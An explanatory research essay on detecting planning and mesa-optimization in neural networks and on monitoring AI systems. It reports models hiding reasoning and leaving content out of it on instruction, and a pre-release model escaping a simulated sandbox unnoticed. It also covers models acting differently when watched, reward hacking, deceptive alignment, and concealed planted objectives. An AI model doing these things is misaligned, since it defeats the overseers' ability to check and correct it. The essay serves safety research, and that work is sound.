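A detector is useful even though language models often write out their reasoning, because a model can leave out what drove its choice, and recent models need the written steps less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A short or empty reasoning text therefore no longer indicates that a model hasn't planned.

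AISI also tested whether models could leave particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

A written plan isn't proof of planning either, because the model may have chosen its action before writing. An experimenter can test this the same way as with a hidden plan, by changing a step in the text and checking whether the later actions change with it. If the actions stay the same, the text played little part in the choice. A change in the actions shows that the text matters, but something the model never wrote down may have shaped the text.

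### Monitoring internal activity in practice

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

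One AISI experiment tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox. According to 凤凰网, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Models also sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored, which is a problem for any behavioural test of planning that a model can recognise.

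These trends have increased interest in reading internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how useful GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is to monitors. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

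Simple probes can also work as monitors when people have clear examples of what they want to catch. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) while the model is still working. Examples of cheating are easier to collect than examples of hidden planning, because a person can see from a finished task that the model cheated, but usually can't tell from an ordinary correct answer whether the model planned it.

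Each measurement's requirements also limit how people could use it. A probe adds very little computation, so it could run on every step. Editing a plan requires running extra copies of the model, and changing a transition requires a controlled environment. A practical detector might therefore run the probe on every step and edit the plan only at steps the probe flags. It would also need to edit the plan at some randomly chosen unflagged steps to estimate how much planning the probe misses.

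## Whether the onset of planning signals mesa-optimization

A planning detector would be most useful for safety if the start of planning meant that a network had become a mesa-optimizer, with its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines mesa-optimizers by their internal search, so behaviour alone can't identify one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any search itself, because its designer did the searching.

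Training selects a network by a base objective, such as reward. If the network is itself an optimizer, it searches according to its own objective, called the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, and it only has to agree with the base objective well enough during training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that looks for routes to red things gets as much reward as one that looks for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that looks for red things would head for the furniture just as skilfully. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

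In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network has learned enough about its training to behave as intended until training ends. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that mesa-optimization could arise in a model trained to predict the next word, not only in reinforcement learning.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. Training has a fixed amount of optimization $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

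$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training has a total optimization power $P$ of 1,000, divided equally among the situations a model faces. Building a search procedure uses 400 of it but adds 10 in every situation. With 10 situations, search lowers the amount each one gets from 100 to 70, but with 100 situations, search raises it from 10 to 16. Search is better when there are more than 40 situations. The assumptions are crude, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, but the conclusion fits the Sokoban network, which learned to plan in a game where every level has a new layout.

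### The argument for monitoring planning

The argument for using planning as a warning has four premises:

1. A mesa-optimizer has to search.
2. Search leaves traces that people can detect.
3. When those traces first appear, mesa-optimization has begun.
4. Early notice gives people time to check the network's objective.

A similar argument motivates FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Sokoban studies by Taufeeque and colleagues. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso worries about an AI that plans for long-term goals nobody understands, because seizing resources helps achieve many goals. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a longer-term agenda of detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and modifying them.

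### Wrong goals without search

Mesa-optimizers, by definition, use search, but the danger may not depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal.

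In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

An agent could play CoinRun this way without planning, by following a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way". Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their experiments didn't test whether the agents planned, so they can't rule out search, but they do show agents competently pursuing a wrong goal in a game where a simple rule would be enough. A reactive agent can't work out a new way to reach a bad outcome, but its reactions may be general enough to reach one anyway.

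The known remedies don't involve planning either. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied levels could still learn wrong goals. Training methods were more robust when they focused on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score.

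### What would count as a trace of search

The forum post *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that learned search may look quite different from textbook algorithms, which generate and compare candidate solutions. People often start with constraints instead. A chess player, for example, looks for threats because any good plan has to deal with them.

One way to measure optimization is by how far a process narrows the options, with each halving counting as one bit. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. If a game-playing network notices a threat that rules out all but 32 plans, it has completed five of those bits before considering any particular plan. A probe that looks for candidate plans would miss those five bits. Even if the probe found nothing, the network might still be searching through threats.

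The onset of planning may be especially hard to detect in language models. Most are transformers, which can't run the same layer twice for one token, so a routine that a search needs five times would have to exist in five places in the network. Such a network may therefore mix rules of thumb with fragments of search, and planning could develop so gradually that it has no clear onset.

NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a search procedure that is separate from its target. If a network has such a procedure, changing only the target should make the network search for something else. This test would also help identify the objective, which evidence of planning doesn't do.

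### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network settles the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They match parts of the network to four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing the final plan. They also argue that the network's learned value differs from its training reward, because it ignores the penalty of 0.1 for each move.

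To test this, they built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When they set the network's initial activity so that both routes were two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, it chose the shorter one. The researchers conclude that the network values a nearly complete plan more than a short one. Choosing the longer route does little harm, because the six extra pushes lose 0.6 in reward and solving a level earns 10.

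The result could also reflect a limited search procedure rather than a preference for longer routes. The network took the longer route only after the researchers had given that route a head start. A monitor that treated every such search shortcut as a separate objective would raise many false alarms.

It is also doubtful whether the network searches in the required sense, since nobody has shown that it compares complete plans for a level. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides by the same team, calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but describes it as having only "sort of a value function". The team used the label before it had worked out the mechanism. A 2024 forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box* calls the network a mesa-optimizer, although the team doubted in a paper from the same year that the network searched.

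A value for paths is also not obviously an objective, because the path channels represent pushes, which are only a means of getting boxes onto targets. Researchers could test whether the network represents that goal separately by editing the target channels to mark an empty square, then checking whether the network plans a route there.

### Optimization without a goal in the world

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the same term for a network that fits a statistical model to its input. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences that follow a hidden rule. As it reads, the trained network appears to build a small model $\Phi$ of the rule and improve it by reducing the squared error

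$$L(\Phi) = \sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - \Phi s_t \rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the item at step $t$. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. If $\Phi$ starts at 0, the error is 10. One step of gradient descent, at a rate of 0.1, raises $\Phi$ to 1 and cuts the error to 2.5. Another raises $\Phi$ to 1.5 and cuts the error to about 0.6. The prediction for the next item rises from 0 to 4 and then to 6, on its way to 8. All this happens in the network's activity while its weights stay fixed.

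This network has an internal objective and improves a solution according to it, but it forms no plan and chooses no actions, so Taufeeque and colleagues don't count it as agentic. *MesaNet* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to solve such optimization problems, which takes more computation. We can therefore learn little about danger from finding optimization inside a network unless we also know what the network is optimizing.

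### Goals supplied by the input

A network can also plan well without having a goal of its own. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that blocks off dead ends in a maze until only the route between two marked points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points it is given, but says its range of possible goals is too narrow for it to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

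Language-model agents also usually get their goals from their input. The agent that Arghal and colleagues studied got its target square from its prompt. A planning detector would raise an alarm whenever the agent planned a route there, even though the agent was following instructions.

Even when the prompt supplies a goal, other things can influence the agent. When the researchers gave the agent two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. A monitor has to compare the goal in the prompt with where the agent goes to detect this influence.

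| Network | Does it plan? | Source of its goal | Result from a planning detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes | Training | Alarm, though the goal is harmless |
| Maze network | Yes | Input | Alarm, though it has no goal of its own |
| Sequence predictor | No, but it optimizes a model | Training | No alarm |
| CoinRun agent | It need not | Training | Possibly no alarm, though the goal is wrong |

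### How much early notice helps

In the Sokoban network, part of the planning mechanism appeared early. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the connections that let one direction of push suppress the others. They measured the average strength of each direction's connections to itself ($a$) and to other directions ($b$), and combined them as

$$\frac{a - b}{|a| + |b|}$$

The score rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training, which the researchers describe as a rapid phase transition. But the score is +1 whenever $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, however weak the connections are, so 0.5 and −0.2 give the same score as 0.005 and −0.002. The jump therefore marks a change of sign, and the connections kept strengthening long afterwards. An alarm based on this score would have gone off early and stayed on for the rest of training.

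Checking early helps because a network that doesn't yet understand that it is in training can't behave well just to pass the check. But its objective may still change. Hubinger and colleagues warn that early in training the mesa-objective could differ greatly from the base objective even in familiar situations. Since any result at that stage, good or bad, might not last, people would have to repeat the check throughout training and could use the onset of planning only to decide when to start.

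### Base rates

Even if all four premises held, an alarm would mean little if most planning networks were harmless. Let $p$ be the share of models with a harmful objective, $d$ the share of those that a detector flags, and $f$ the share of other models that it flags. The probability that a flagged model is harmful is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The figures in this example are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a harmful objective. One detector tests for any planning and flags 95% of the harmful models and 60% of the rest. Another tests for planning towards an objective that the task did not supply and flags 80% of the harmful models and 2% of the rest.

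| | Any planning | Planning towards an unsupplied objective |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Other models flagged, out of 9,900 | 5,940 | 198 |
| Chance that a flagged model is harmful | 1.6% | 29% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is harmful | 0.13% | 0.21% |

If a detector flags any planning, an alarm raises the probability that a model is harmful only from 1% to 1.6%, and people would have to investigate about 6,000 models to find 95 harmful ones. With the more specific detector, they would investigate 278 models to find 80 harmful ones, so most alarms would still be false. For half of its alarms to be correct, that detector could flag only about 0.8% of the harmless models.

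The planning detector is more useful when it doesn't flag a model, since an unflagged model is very unlikely to be harmful. But this depends on nearly all harmful models being planners. If the detector flagged only 60% of harmful models because many of them were like the CoinRun agents, a model's probability of being harmful would be 1% whether or not it was flagged.

### Reading the objective

A monitor therefore has to determine what a network's plans aim at and whether that aim came from the task. One approach is to change only the goal in the input. If the decoded plan still ends in the same place, something other than that goal determines where it ends. The experimenter can then look for the feature responsible, for instance by painting the doors blue, and edit the network's internal representation of that feature to see whether the plan changes.

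Finding something in the network that looks like a value doesn't show that the agent pursues it. The CoinRun agents had a critic, which learned to estimate future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Someone looking only at the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, but it just kept going right.

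Most experiments on finding hidden objectives use language models in which researchers have planted one. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit the behaviour. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is lenient, because a real auditor would not know which of the ten guesses to believe.

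| Tool given to the investigator, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it in many varied ways | 51.6% |
| Editing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or edit internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to investigate, but they made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

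Investigators can also fail to make good use of evidence from inside a model. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that breaks the model's activity down into recognisable concepts found some related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

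AuditBench only partly tests the ability to find mesa-objectives. Many of its hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, need no planning. The researchers also planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to use those traces. It uses a tool to describe in words how a model's internal activity differs before and after extra training, because hidden objectives typically enter at that stage. This wouldn't work directly on the Sokoban network, which learned its goal during its original training. The nearest equivalent would be to compare copies saved before and after it began to plan.

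Other tools answer questions about a model's goals from its activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one, LatentQA, which trains a second model on activity recorded while the first processes prompts designed to give it a particular goal or persona. The paper warns that such a tool may reconstruct the prompt from the activity and infer the answer from it. The tool would then do well when the goal came from the prompt but fail when the model had a goal of its own. To check for this, researchers could train two copies of a model towards different goals and give both the same prompt that mentions neither goal. A tool that only reconstructs the prompt would give the same answer for both.
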